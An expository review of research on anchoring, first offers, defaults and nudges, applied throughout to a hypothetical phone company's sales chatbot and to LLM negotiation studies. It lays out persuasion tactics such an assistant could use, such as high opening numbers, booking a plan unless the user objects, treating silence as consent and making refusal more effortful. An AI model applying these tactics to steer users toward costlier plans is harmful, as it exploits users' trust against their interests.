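If people adjust away from an anchor but stop too soon, those with less time to adjust should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formal model and tested the prediction in four studies with 898 people, but could not confirm it. The anchoring effect vanished in two of the studies, where people could respond faster because they answered on a visual scale or chose between two alternatives. They recommend discarding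 this version of the model, though they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising direction for research.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. In this explanation, people consider whether the anchor could be correct, which brings to mind facts that fit it, and they then base their estimate on those facts. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, give the example of a townhouse listed at $750,000. The price leads a buyer to notice the spacious backyard and oak floors, which make a high price seem appropriate.

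The evidence for selective accessibility is mixed. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and others that reports failures to replicate one of the theory's key results. But Petrowsky and colleagues measured eight possible mechanisms in two preregistered negotiation experiments with 2,121 people, and found that selective accessibility accounted for the effect of the first offer on counteroffers. They randomised the offers but not the thoughts, which weakens the evidence that the thoughts caused the counteroffers. A buyer who has already settled on a high counteroffer may think of a home's selling points, such as its oak floors, afterwards to justify it.

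Other theories don't require the anchor to change anyone's opinion of the house. According to scale distortion theory, considering a small number makes larger numbers seem larger. After hearing about the $15 Basic plan, a customer may feel that $40 is a lot of money and name a lower price for Unlimited, even though they think as well of it as before. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people avoid answers that feel too extreme, and reports that an anchor makes estimates far from it feel more extreme.

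Which of these is correct matters to a company with fixed prices. If an anchor brings good features of the Unlimited plan to mind, it could persuade a customer to buy. If it only changes the number the customer uses to express the same opinion, the customer might name a higher price when asked and still turn down the plan.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* compared the theories by varying many features of the standard procedure in one preregistered project with 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when people were under cognitive load and when the anchors were more extreme, and weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject. These patterns fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. They also fit "noise" accounts, which hold that anchors have more influence when people's estimates are more variable.

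The metastudy thus favours the kind of theory that Röseler and colleagues failed to confirm, although load and time pressure are different ways of limiting thought. Röseler and a different group of colleagues had also reported replications in which load made no difference. It is probably too early to settle on one mechanism, and there may be more than one.

### The size of the effect and where it weakens

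Anchoring is much better established than any of its explanations. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes, including 1,280 from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. These comparisons averaged g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), where g is d with a small correction for sample size. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a high anchor gave a higher answer than about 80% of those who saw a low one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it.

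The results vary a lot around the average of 0.825. About 94% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast of any particular anchor's effect. Four of these differences matter most for a chatbot.

Anchors have little or no effect when people merely see a number without comparing it with anything. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a blog post on replication in psychology, distinguishes such incidental numbers from a case where someone reads that the world's most expensive car costs $5 million and then estimates the price of a BMW. Many credible studies support the second kind of anchoring, but the post and a 2020 meta-analysis by Shanks and others both reject the incidental kind. Li and colleagues mention an experiment with an incidental number, in which people priced a meal at a restaurant called either Studio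 17 or Studio 97. The evidence against incidental anchoring also applies to chatbot names, so a phone company probably can't raise what people will pay by calling its assistant Agent 97.

Anchoring effects are also smaller when the anchor and the answer are on different dimensions, as when someone hears a tax rate in per cent and then names a price in dollars. Both adjustment and selective accessibility predict this, because a tax rate is not a possible price to adjust from, and the facts it brings to mind are of little use in setting a price.

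Numbers that people know to be random also have less influence, which suggests that part of the usual effect comes from people treating the anchor as a hint. Li and colleagues point out that when an experimenter presents a fixed number without explaining it, participants may assume there is a reason for it. Likewise, if an assistant asks "Would you pay more than $60 for unlimited data?", the user may reasonably infer that some people do.

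Evidence conflicts on whether incentives reduce anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. The metastudy varied incentives directly and found that they had a small effect or none. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint, reports both results. The direct test is better evidence about cause, so it seems unlikely that having real money at stake protects people much. Instructions to counteract anchoring reduced it in both the comparison across studies and the metastudy, which is encouraging for anyone building an assistant for that purpose.

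Anchors have less influence on what people will pay than the early experiments suggested. Li and colleagues pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and found a moderate overall correlation between the anchor and the answer. The correlation was stronger when the anchor wasn't random, when the experiment took place outside the laboratory, and when people were buying rather than selling. Incentives made no clear difference. A customer discussing a phone plan with an assistant meets all three conditions for a stronger effect, but these are comparisons between studies, and the studies weren't designed to test phone sales.

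### Anchors in a conversation about phone plans

An assistant can introduce a number in several ways without saying anything false.

| Move | Possible message | What the user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| First price | "Our top plan is $90 a month. Unlimited is $40." | Unlimited is cheap for this company |
| Suggested amount | "You could set a $50 limit on extras. What limit would you like?" | $50 is a sensible limit |
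| Range | "Plans usually cost between $30 and $90. What did you have in mind?" | $15 would be unusually low |
| Order of options | "Would you like 50, 20, 10 or 5 gigabytes?" | Possibly that 50 is the normal choice |

The assistant can also reproduce the standard anchoring procedure almost exactly. It can ask "Were you expecting to pay more or less than $60?", which requires the user to consider the number, and after the reply ask how much they want to spend. Splitting the questions across turns may not weaken the effect much, since a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference in the metastudy. It is unclear whether an anchor would last through ten turns about roaming charges.

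Li and colleagues focused on single anchors because people process several anchors in a more complex way, so their average doesn't show how a user responds to a range such as $30 to $90.

Another difficulty is that most phone customers choose between plans with set prices rather than naming a price themselves. This resembles the choice between two alternatives in which Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring disappeared, although that was in a fast laboratory task. On present evidence, anchors are more likely to affect a number the user supplies, such as a spending limit, data allowance or counteroffer, than a choice between Basic and Unlimited plans.

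In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are not reliable. A customer who follows one anchor closely may therefore ignore the next. A company that used a few earlier answers to find the most susceptible users and show them the highest numbers would often pick the wrong people.

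### The order of answers in a meditation app

Bowen and Beam (2026), in *Goal Setting and Anchoring Effects on Meditation Using a Digital Platform*, tested the last of these moves on Spotify, though not in a chat. Their experiment included 18,559 users who had listened to a particular meditation teacher. Some saw a pop-up asking how many days they intended to listen to the teacher over the next seven days. One version listed the answers from "0 days" up to "4 days or more", and the other reversed that order. Both ended with "Prefer not to say". A control group rated the teacher instead.

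When the highest goal came first, 37.4% of those who responded chose "Prefer not to say", compared with 25.3% when the lowest came first. Among people who did set a goal, the goals also differed depending on the order. Those who saw the highest option first then listened on an average of 1.30 days, compared with 1.15 days for those who saw the lowest first (d = 0.09).

This small difference in listening may have nothing to do with anchoring. Putting the most ambitious goal at the top could have led people who weren't very keen on meditating to choose "Prefer not to say". The remaining group would then listen more often even if the order changed nobody's behaviour. When Bowen and Beam included the people who chose "Prefer not to say", the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.50), which fits this explanation. The goal question also didn't increase listening overall. Users who saw either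 version averaged 0.96 days and the control group averaged 0.94.

It is also debatable whether the order of a list is an anchor. Both versions contained the same numbers, and Bowen and Beam suggest people may have taken the first option that seemed reasonable. Either way, the result should worry a company that wants its assistant to mention 50 gigabytes first. Some users may choose a bigger allowance, but others may stop answering, and an analysis of completed orders alone would miss them.

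### Weight of advice

When a chatbot suggests a number, following it can be entirely reasonable. Researchers who study advice measure how far people follow it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a user expects to need 10 gigabytes, the assistant suggests 20, and the user settles on 14, the weight is 4/10, or 0.40. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the suggestion, and 1 means the user adopted it. The formula looks like the anchoring index, but it measures one person's change of mind rather than the difference between two groups.

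How much weight someone should give to advice depends on how accurate it is. Suppose the user's own estimate and the advice are both right on average, and their errors are independent. The combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the user's error and a is the typical size of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, w is 0.5. If the adviser's errors are half as large, w is 0.8, and if they are twice as large, w is 0.2. A weight above zero is therefore no proof of anchoring, and ignoring good advice would be the mistake.

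In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how closely medical experts followed numbers from an AI. They asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an image-recognition system. The system, which was not a chatbot, displayed its estimate and marked the cells it had detected. For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image.

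The final estimates were about halfway between the experts' original estimates and the AI's. In a statistical model of these final estimates, the expert's original estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's coefficient was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect. Less experienced experts relied on the AI more.

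By the formula above, 0.44 is close to the right weight for an adviser about as accurate as the expert. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that it would generally be rational to give well-intentioned, independent advice a weight of about 50%, and that people usually give advice only about 30%. Using the AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

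The AI did cause some mistakes. Direct DNA sequencing needs tumour cells to make up at least 25% of a sample to work properly. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The experts also moved towards the AI's number when it was inaccurate, though less strongly. Even then, they may not have been irrational, because they had to judge the quality of each prediction from an image they found difficult themselves.

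The study probably also overstates the AI's influence, because experts rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks later and no group judged the images twice without the AI. The measure behind the figure of "about halfway" uses absolute distances, so it counts changes away from the AI's number as well as towards it. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert then says 30%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.50, but this measure gives 0.25. The statistical model has a related problem, because the AI's number and an expert's second estimate both depend on what is in the image, so they would tend to agree even if the expert never saw the AI's number.

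To identify anchoring, researchers would have to show that people's judgements move towards a number even when they know it is worthless. With a sales assistant, the user usually can't tell whether a number is worthless. A suggestion of twenty gigabytes could be good advice based on the user's past consumption, or bad advice that the company chose because that plan earns it the most. A user who follows the bad advice may have made no error of reasoning. The company has taken advantage of reasonable trust, and teaching people about anchoring wouldn't protect them from that.

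### First offers in negotiation

Some phone customers do haggle, for instance when they threaten to leave for a rival company. Companies also already use chatbots to haggle. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that Walmart has used them to negotiate with suppliers, and that the clothing retailer ASOS has used a bot called Nibble to haggle with customers.

Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 374 effects from 90 studies of negotiations between people, with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer did better than those who waited (g = 0.42), and ambitious first offers led to better prices than moderate ones (g = 1.14). But ambitious offers also led to fewer deals (g = −0.42) and left the other side feeling worse about the negotiation (g = −0.40). In the two experiments, anger explained both drawbacks. All the effects were smaller in complicated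 negotiations with several issues.

The gain in price applies only to negotiations that ended in a deal. Suppose 80 out of 100 customers agree to an average price of $37 when the assistant opens at $40 for Unlimited, and 90 agree to an average of $34 when it opens at $36. The lower opening brings in more money each month ($3,060 against $2,960), despite the lower average price.

Besides providing a number, a seller's first offer may give the customer an idea of the lowest price the seller would accept, or suggest that the seller has other buyers. A customer who makes a higher counteroffer for these reasons is responding to evidence, even if it is misleading. The large effect of ambitious first offers is therefore an upper limit on how much anchoring contributes.

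### Language models bargaining with each other

Researchers have mostly studied first offers by chatbots in simulations where one language model plays the seller and another the buyer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations over 161 items from an online marketplace, twice per item in each condition. In one condition, the seller had no special instructions. In another, the researchers prompted it to open above its target price, and in a third they also warned the buyer about this strategy.

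They scored each deal from the buyer's point of view. A score of 1 meant the buyer paid its target price, and 0 meant it paid the highest acceptable price, which was 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The table shows the average score without an anchor and how far it fell when the seller used one.

| Buyer | Score without anchor | Fall with anchor | Fall with anchor and warning |
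|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

A fall of 0.38 is about 27% of the gap between the two target prices. For an apartment where the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, that is about $270.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, are less prone to anchoring. This is clearly true of QwQ, which lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, with or without a warning about the seller's strategy. It is only partly true of o1, which lost less than GPT-4o with the warning but slightly more without it. Although o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, that shows better bargaining rather than resistance to anchoring. All four models are old by late 2026.

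The simulation doesn't isolate the first number either, because an instruction to open high may affect everything the seller does afterwards. In one pair of dialogues about the apartment, the seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the seller with it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, but the price would have risen by less than $200 if the buyer had only moved part of the way towards the higher number. The seller may have held out for more in later turns, or the two dialogues may have differed by chance.

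In newer simulations too, opening offers correlate with final terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which includes bargaining between copies of Gemini 3 Pro over supply contracts, the quantity in the buyer's opening offer had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity. But some buyers had higher demand than others, and a buyer who needs more will both ask for more and end up with more. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer. It also reports that with smaller models such as GPT-4o mini, the buyer sometimes followed an offer with a lower one, which people rarely do when they are trying to reach a deal.

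A more serious reason not to treat these models as stand-ins for customers is that they rate anchored negotiations differently from people. Takenami and colleagues gave their agents a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people and examined 50 negotiations closely. In 32 of them, GPT-4o buyers gave more favourable answers when the seller had used an anchor, even though they paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers treated the seller's concession as a success. By contrast, people who received ambitious offers were less satisfied in the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled. A company that tested its opening prices on simulated customers might wrongly conclude that high anchors make customers more satisfied.

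### Chatbots bargaining with people

In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people played suppliers and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The suppliers were business students in two experiments and professional negotiators in the third. The chatbot negotiated either competitively or collaboratively. The competitive chatbot obtained bigger discounts and better payment terms, and reached agreement faster. Suppliers trusted the collaborative one more, were happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. Whether the item was routine or hard to obtain made no significant difference.

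This resembles the trade-off that Petrowsky and colleagues found for ambitious first offers. The experiments show that a chatbot's manner affects what people agree to, but they can't show how much of that effect, if any, came from anchoring on the first offer, because the two approaches differed in more than their opening numbers. Suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot also used more insistent and intimidating language themselves, so the whole conversation changed.

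An earlier agent came closer to using a pure anchor. In *Using Intelligent Agents to Examine Gender in Negotiations*, Johnson, DeVault and colleagues had 440 computer science students negotiate a job offer with a virtual recruiter. The recruiter opened with a tough offer on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation, which was meant to anchor the students. It was also designed to be anchored itself. It first tried to claim 60% of the value at stake, but a strong opening from the student could lower this to 40%. The researchers were studying the wording of job advertisements, so every student received the same first offer and there was no group with a milder one for comparison.

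Other experiments vary the negotiating partner rather than the number. Fu and colleagues, who compared bargaining with a human and with a GPT-based agent, describe a 2024 study by Shen and Jin in which people imagined negotiating as consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm than when it was a human, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. If this also happens in real negotiations, a chatbot's first offer could have more influence than a salesperson's, but this would be due to the chatbot's apparent expertise and not to anchoring alone.

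No published trial appears to have randomised a chatbot's first offer to people while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. The phone company's assistant could open at $40 with half of the customers who haggle and at $36 with the rest, using the same wording and the same rule for every later offer. Some customers in each group could be told that the computer had picked the opening price at random. If those customers still agreed to pay more after the higher opening, they couldn't have been influenced by it as a clue to what the company would accept. The researchers would also have to count the customers who gave up, since a high opening offer can drive people away.

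## How defaults work, and defaults in a dialogue

A default can change what people end up with even if they say nothing. The best-known evidence comes from a large American company's 401(k), a US retirement savings plan. Employees originally had to sign up, but the company began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. The plan's economic terms stayed the same. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired before and after the change. The participation rates usually quoted from their study are about 49% for those hired before and 86% for those hired after. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* describes participation among new employees as more than doubling, presumably compared with earlier employees when they were equally new to the job.

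The company also had to pick a contribution rate and an investment fund for people who didn't choose their own. Many of those it enrolled kept both, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default brought people into the plan, but it also kept many of them at a savings rate they probably wouldn't have picked, so some missed out on money their employer would have added if they had saved more.

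### Endorsement, ease and endowment

Researchers who pooled the studies on defaults describe three channels through which they work in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*.

Endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. Madrian and Shea concluded that this partly explained their results, because employees seemed to treat the default fund as investment advice. A new employee who knows nothing about funds may reasonably assume that the company chose a sensible one, just as a phone customer may take a suggested number as a hint.

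Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than leaving it. Leaving may take one click, or it may require filling out several forms, as under Austria's organ donation law. Even a small effort can keep people on a default for a long time if they can postpone it. Suppose the phone company puts a user on the $40 Unlimited plan by default, when the $15 Basic plan would be enough. Switching takes a ten-minute call and would save $25 a month. Waiting one more day costs only about 83 cents, so the user may put off the call. The same is true the next day, and the user may go on overpaying for years.

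Endowment means people feel they already have the default option, so leaving it feels like giving something up. Prospect theory predicts that they weigh this loss more heavily than an equal gain. Query theory, which explains framing by the order in which people recall reasons, suggests that they first think of reasons to keep what they have.

The retirement plan combined all three channels, so it can't show how much each contributed. An experiment could remove them one at a time. If the phone company told users that a computer had picked their default plan at random, they would have no reason to take it as advice. If users had to press a button for either plan, keeping the default would be no easier than switching. And if they chose before the plan started, they would have less reason to feel that the default was already theirs.

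### What happens to the savings later

Enrolling more people doesn't necessarily make them save much more in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises an employee's contribution rate on set dates unless they opt out) or both. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

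Automatic enrolment and escalation seem to raise savings by an average of 2.6% of income if researchers look only at the first year and assume that most people accept escalation, as early studies did. Choi and colleagues followed people for longer, subtracted the money they withdrew or forfeited, and put the average at 0.6%. Automatic enrolment on its own also added 0.6%, and escalation added 0.2% where firms already had automatic enrolment.

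Part of the gap closed because people who had to sign up did so later. In one such group, shown in a graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation rose from about 25% after one month to about 80% after 20 months. Many employees also left their firm before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who left withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

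An earlier study put acceptance of escalation at about 85%, but in a larger set of 21 firms, only 43% of employees let their contributions rise on the first escalation date and 29% on the third. Those who refused the increases had kept one default and then rejected another from the same employer.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that employees who leave will behave the same way in an identical plan at their next job. Employees also accept escalation more often in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Using Vanguard's rates raises the estimate for firms that introduced both policies together from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, still well below what the early studies implied.

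Choi and colleagues also describe a model by the economist Choukhmane, in which workers face a cost of $250 whenever they opt in, opt out or change their contribution. This cost, job turnover and employer contributions that workers earn only gradually are together enough to explain why new employees don't rush to join and automatically enrolled ones don't rush to leave. People who know they can catch up later lose little by doing nothing now, so following a default isn't necessarily a mistake.

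The same distinction applies to a sales chatbot. Counting how many people accept Unlimited at the end of the conversation gives the short-run effect. The company also needs to know how many switch to Basic after their first bill, though customers on a two-year contract may not be able to switch.

### The average effect of a default

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). They describe this as people choosing the preselected option "27 percent more often" when there are two options. They seem to mean percentage points, since a 27-point gap around an even split (63.5% against 36.5%) corresponds to a d of about 0.6.

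Most of the studies found that people favoured the default, but several found no significant effect and two found that people moved away from it. Defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental ones. The researchers suggest that this is because people care less about some choices than others. Few people have strong feelings about search engines, for example, and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. Environmental views are stronger and more divided, so more people will make the effort to leave a default they dislike.

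Defaults were also more effective when their design suggested a recommendation (endorsement) or the status quo (endowment). The researchers had expected ease to matter too, but they found support only for the other two parts of their theory. Ease may still be important. Almost every default makes one option easier to choose, so the studies may not have differed enough to detect its contribution.

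These findings suggest that a default phone plan could have a large effect, because choosing a plan is a consumer decision and many users don't know how much data they need. But how well the default works as an endorsement depends on users' trust in the company. A user who suspects that the company has preselected its most profitable plan may take the default as a warning.

### The dispute over nudges in general

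Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about whether nudges have any average effect. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Several other groups then reanalysed the data to correct for unpublished null results.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of how results go missing, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. This lowered the average effect estimate to d = 0.04 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.14). Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got estimates from −0.01 to 0.08.

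The result for defaults is less clear. They belong to the "structure" category, which covers changes to how a choice is arranged. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the category's average from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. By contrast, they found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders.

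DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided missing results by using the complete records of two US nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge changed the behaviour it targeted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute most of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The comparison is a good reason to distrust large average effects in journals, although neither figure is an estimate for defaults.

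Another objection is that these averages don't mean much, with or without a correction. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The smallest (d = −0.24) came from a menu that put the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The largest (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions, which the scientist who ran the study didn't consider a nudge. Averaging the two gives 1.42, which wouldn't help anyone predict the effect of a new menu.

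Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 reassessment, questions the near-zero averages. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so many small positive effects imply a curve centred near zero, with many negative effects too. Because few negative effects appear in the data, the corrections treat the missing ones as unpublished. But perhaps most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones, and hardly any backfire, which would produce much the same published effects. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also noticed that the negative side of the distribution seemed cut off, but considered publication bias the likely reason.

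Replication Index used a method that doesn't assume a bell curve and estimated an average of d = 0.37 (0.14 to 0.60) for positive results. This is evidence that some nudges work, but it doesn't predict the effect of a new nudge, because nobody knows in advance whether its result will be positive. Even if true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would average about 0.24. The number of missing results is also uncertain, because the new method's estimate of the share of positive studies that would reach significance ranges from 17% to 73%.

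People on both sides of this dispute regard defaults as an exception. Szaszi and colleagues say they are one of the few nudges that researchers can expect to have large and consistent effects, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence. Simmons and colleagues point out that publication bias could even make defaults look less effective than they are, because researchers may not bother to test something they already know works.

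The best evidence for defaults comes from records of what employees did, not from an average of small experiments. Choi and colleagues cite several studies of such records showing that automatic enrolment greatly increases participation. The size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that interventions without financial incentives had an average effect of zero on environmental decisions. The average of the 11 estimates it classed as nudges fell from 0.35 to 0.17 after correction, which left the question undecided for nudges.

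The choice of estimate would matter a lot to the phone company. Suppose 40% of users choose Unlimited when neither plan is the default. A standard approximation converts d into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^(π·d/√3)

Multiplying the original odds of 40 to 60 by this ratio gives the share who would choose Unlimited as the default.

| Estimate | d | Share choosing Unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 70% |
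| All nudges, uncorrected (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 59% |
| Structure nudges, corrected, most precise estimates (Maier and colleagues) | 0.23 | 50% |
| Structure nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 45% |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 42% |

The 70% is probably too high as a forecast, because it predates the newest corrections and comes from studies that researchers chose to run and publish. The 42% is probably too low, because it includes reminders and information. A company that wants a better estimate would have to run its own test.

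### Defaults in a conversation about phone plans

In a chat, an assistant can set a true default, which takes effect if the user does nothing. It can also use other techniques that influence the user in some of the same ways.

| Form | Possible message | Main channels | If the user doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking unless the user objects | "I'll move you to Unlimited on Monday unless you'd rather I didn't." | Ease, endorsement | The user gets Unlimited |
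| Single recommendation | "Unlimited would suit you best. Shall I set it up?" | Endorsement, some ease | Nothing changes |
| Current plan | "You're on Unlimited now. Do you want to keep it or move to Basic?" | Endowment | The user keeps Unlimited |
| Action taken alone | "I've renewed Unlimited for you. You can cancel in the app." | All three | The user already has Unlimited |

The user has to agree to a single recommendation, so it isn't strictly a default, but typing "yes" is still easier than asking what else is available, especially for someone who doesn't know that Basic exists. The endorsement may also be stronger than on a web form, because a recommendation at the end of a conversation sounds like a conclusion about that user, even if the assistant recommends Unlimited to everyone.

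Choosing the order in which an assistant lists plans is similar to these techniques but weaker. In an experiment with a shopping chatbot, listing sponsored items first had no detectable effect.

An assistant can also control how easy it is to refuse a default. On a form, users can untick a box and carry on. In a chat, the assistant can respond to an objection with "Are you sure? You ran out of data twice last month," and each further reply the user has to write makes refusing more work. An assistant could also make refusal easier than it is on a form, by letting the user type "Basic, please" instead of searching through a settings menu. Conversation in itself therefore doesn't make defaults stronger or weaker.

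Silence is also harder to interpret in a chat than on a form. Someone who submits a form probably had the ticked box in front of them, but a user who closes a chat window may never have read the last message. If the assistant then books Unlimited, it is treating that silence as consent. The risk is greatest when the assistant acts alone, because the user may not find out until the bill arrives.

### Keeping the current option

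In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested the "current plan" form with 1,100 people, using the three scenarios from their earlier, smaller experiment. These were the road-safety budget, the two college jobs, and a choice between investing in a moderate-risk company and a high-risk one. The chatbot described either option as current, or neither. In the investment scenario, the current option was the company in which the person's inherited money was already invested.

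Before choosing, each person had either the simple or the demanding dialogue that Pilli and Nallur also used in their framing experiment. The table shows how many people chose the first option in each scenario.

| Option | Dialogue | When it was current | When neither was | When the other was | Reported h | h from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | Simple | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
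| 60/40 budget | Demanding | 47% | 20% | 16% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| College A | Simple | 70% | 55% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| College A | Demanding | 71% | 57% | 57% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Moderate risk | Simple | 74% | 73% | 78% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Moderate risk | Demanding | 80% | 74% | 79% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The paper's tables give 22% and 21% for the moderate-risk company instead of 78% and 79%. Those figures would mean a very large status quo effect, but Pilli and Nallur report none, and their values of h fit only if the tables have swapped the two companies' figures. The last column gives h recalculated from the number of people who chose each option. It differs slightly from the paper's value for the budget and is clearly lower for the jobs.

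The budget result is convincing either way. Describing the 60/40 split as the current one raised its share by 27 or 28 points compared with the neutral chat, and the overall effect was about as large as in the original questionnaire study (h = 0.78). This shows that a status quo effect can carry over to a chat. The effect on job choices was smaller, with an h of about 0.33 (interval 0.07 to 0.58) when calculated from the combined counts of both dialogues, far below the 1.26 in the original study. The investment scenario showed no effect, and the original study had found only weak evidence of one there.

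The demanding dialogue made no detectable difference, although people rated it as much more mentally demanding (d = 1.08). Pilli and Nallur describe the effects as slightly stronger after it, but the counts show slightly weaker budget and job effects. In their companion framing experiment, they had found hints that mental load makes people more susceptible. The null result agrees better with the research summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), which suggests that nudges work about equally well whether people decide automatically or deliberately. According to that summary, it matters more whether people already wanted the option.

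Because everyone had to state a choice, neither option took effect automatically, and keeping the current one took no less effort than changing it. The experiment therefore ruled out ease as an explanation and left mainly endowment, perhaps with some endorsement, since somebody must once have thought the current budget was sensible. It doesn't show what happens when an assistant books a plan unless the user objects, where the effect could be larger.

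Some of the people who stayed with their college may also have had a good reason. One college was on the east coast and the other on the west, so leaving a current job meant moving across the country, while a new graduate with two offers might have to move anyway. Phone customers may likewise keep their current plan because they know it works. To isolate the label's effect, an assistant would have to describe a plan as current to people who would lose nothing by switching.

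### A preselected option against the choice of the majority

An assistant can also recommend an option by saying that most other customers choose it, which is called social proof. In *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, Rüger, Janssen and colleagues compared social proof with a default. They asked 110 students to imagine buying a €59.99 hoodie online and showed them a screenshot of a chatbot at the checkout. For 47 students, the chatbot had preselected a more sustainable shipping option. The other 63 read that 76% of customers had chosen that option.

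The students then rated how likely they were to choose standard shipping on a six-point scale. The average was 4.48 with the default and 3.66 with social proof (d of about 0.49), so social proof promoted sustainable shipping more than the default did. Students who saw social proof also agreed more strongly that the chatbot had guided their decision (3.89 against 3.06).

Rüger and colleagues call this perceived manipulation. The result contrasts with earlier research they cite, in which people expected defaults, but not social proof, to threaten their autonomy. But the study's question doesn't distinguish manipulation from help, because a customer could also say, as praise, that a good shop assistant had guided their decision.

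They also conclude that social proof worked partly because it made people feel more manipulated. In their analysis, this feeling accounts for about a quarter of the difference in shipping choices. But they measured it after the students had seen the chatbot and didn't vary it separately. Students persuaded by the 76% figure would naturally say that the chatbot had guided them, so the feeling could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

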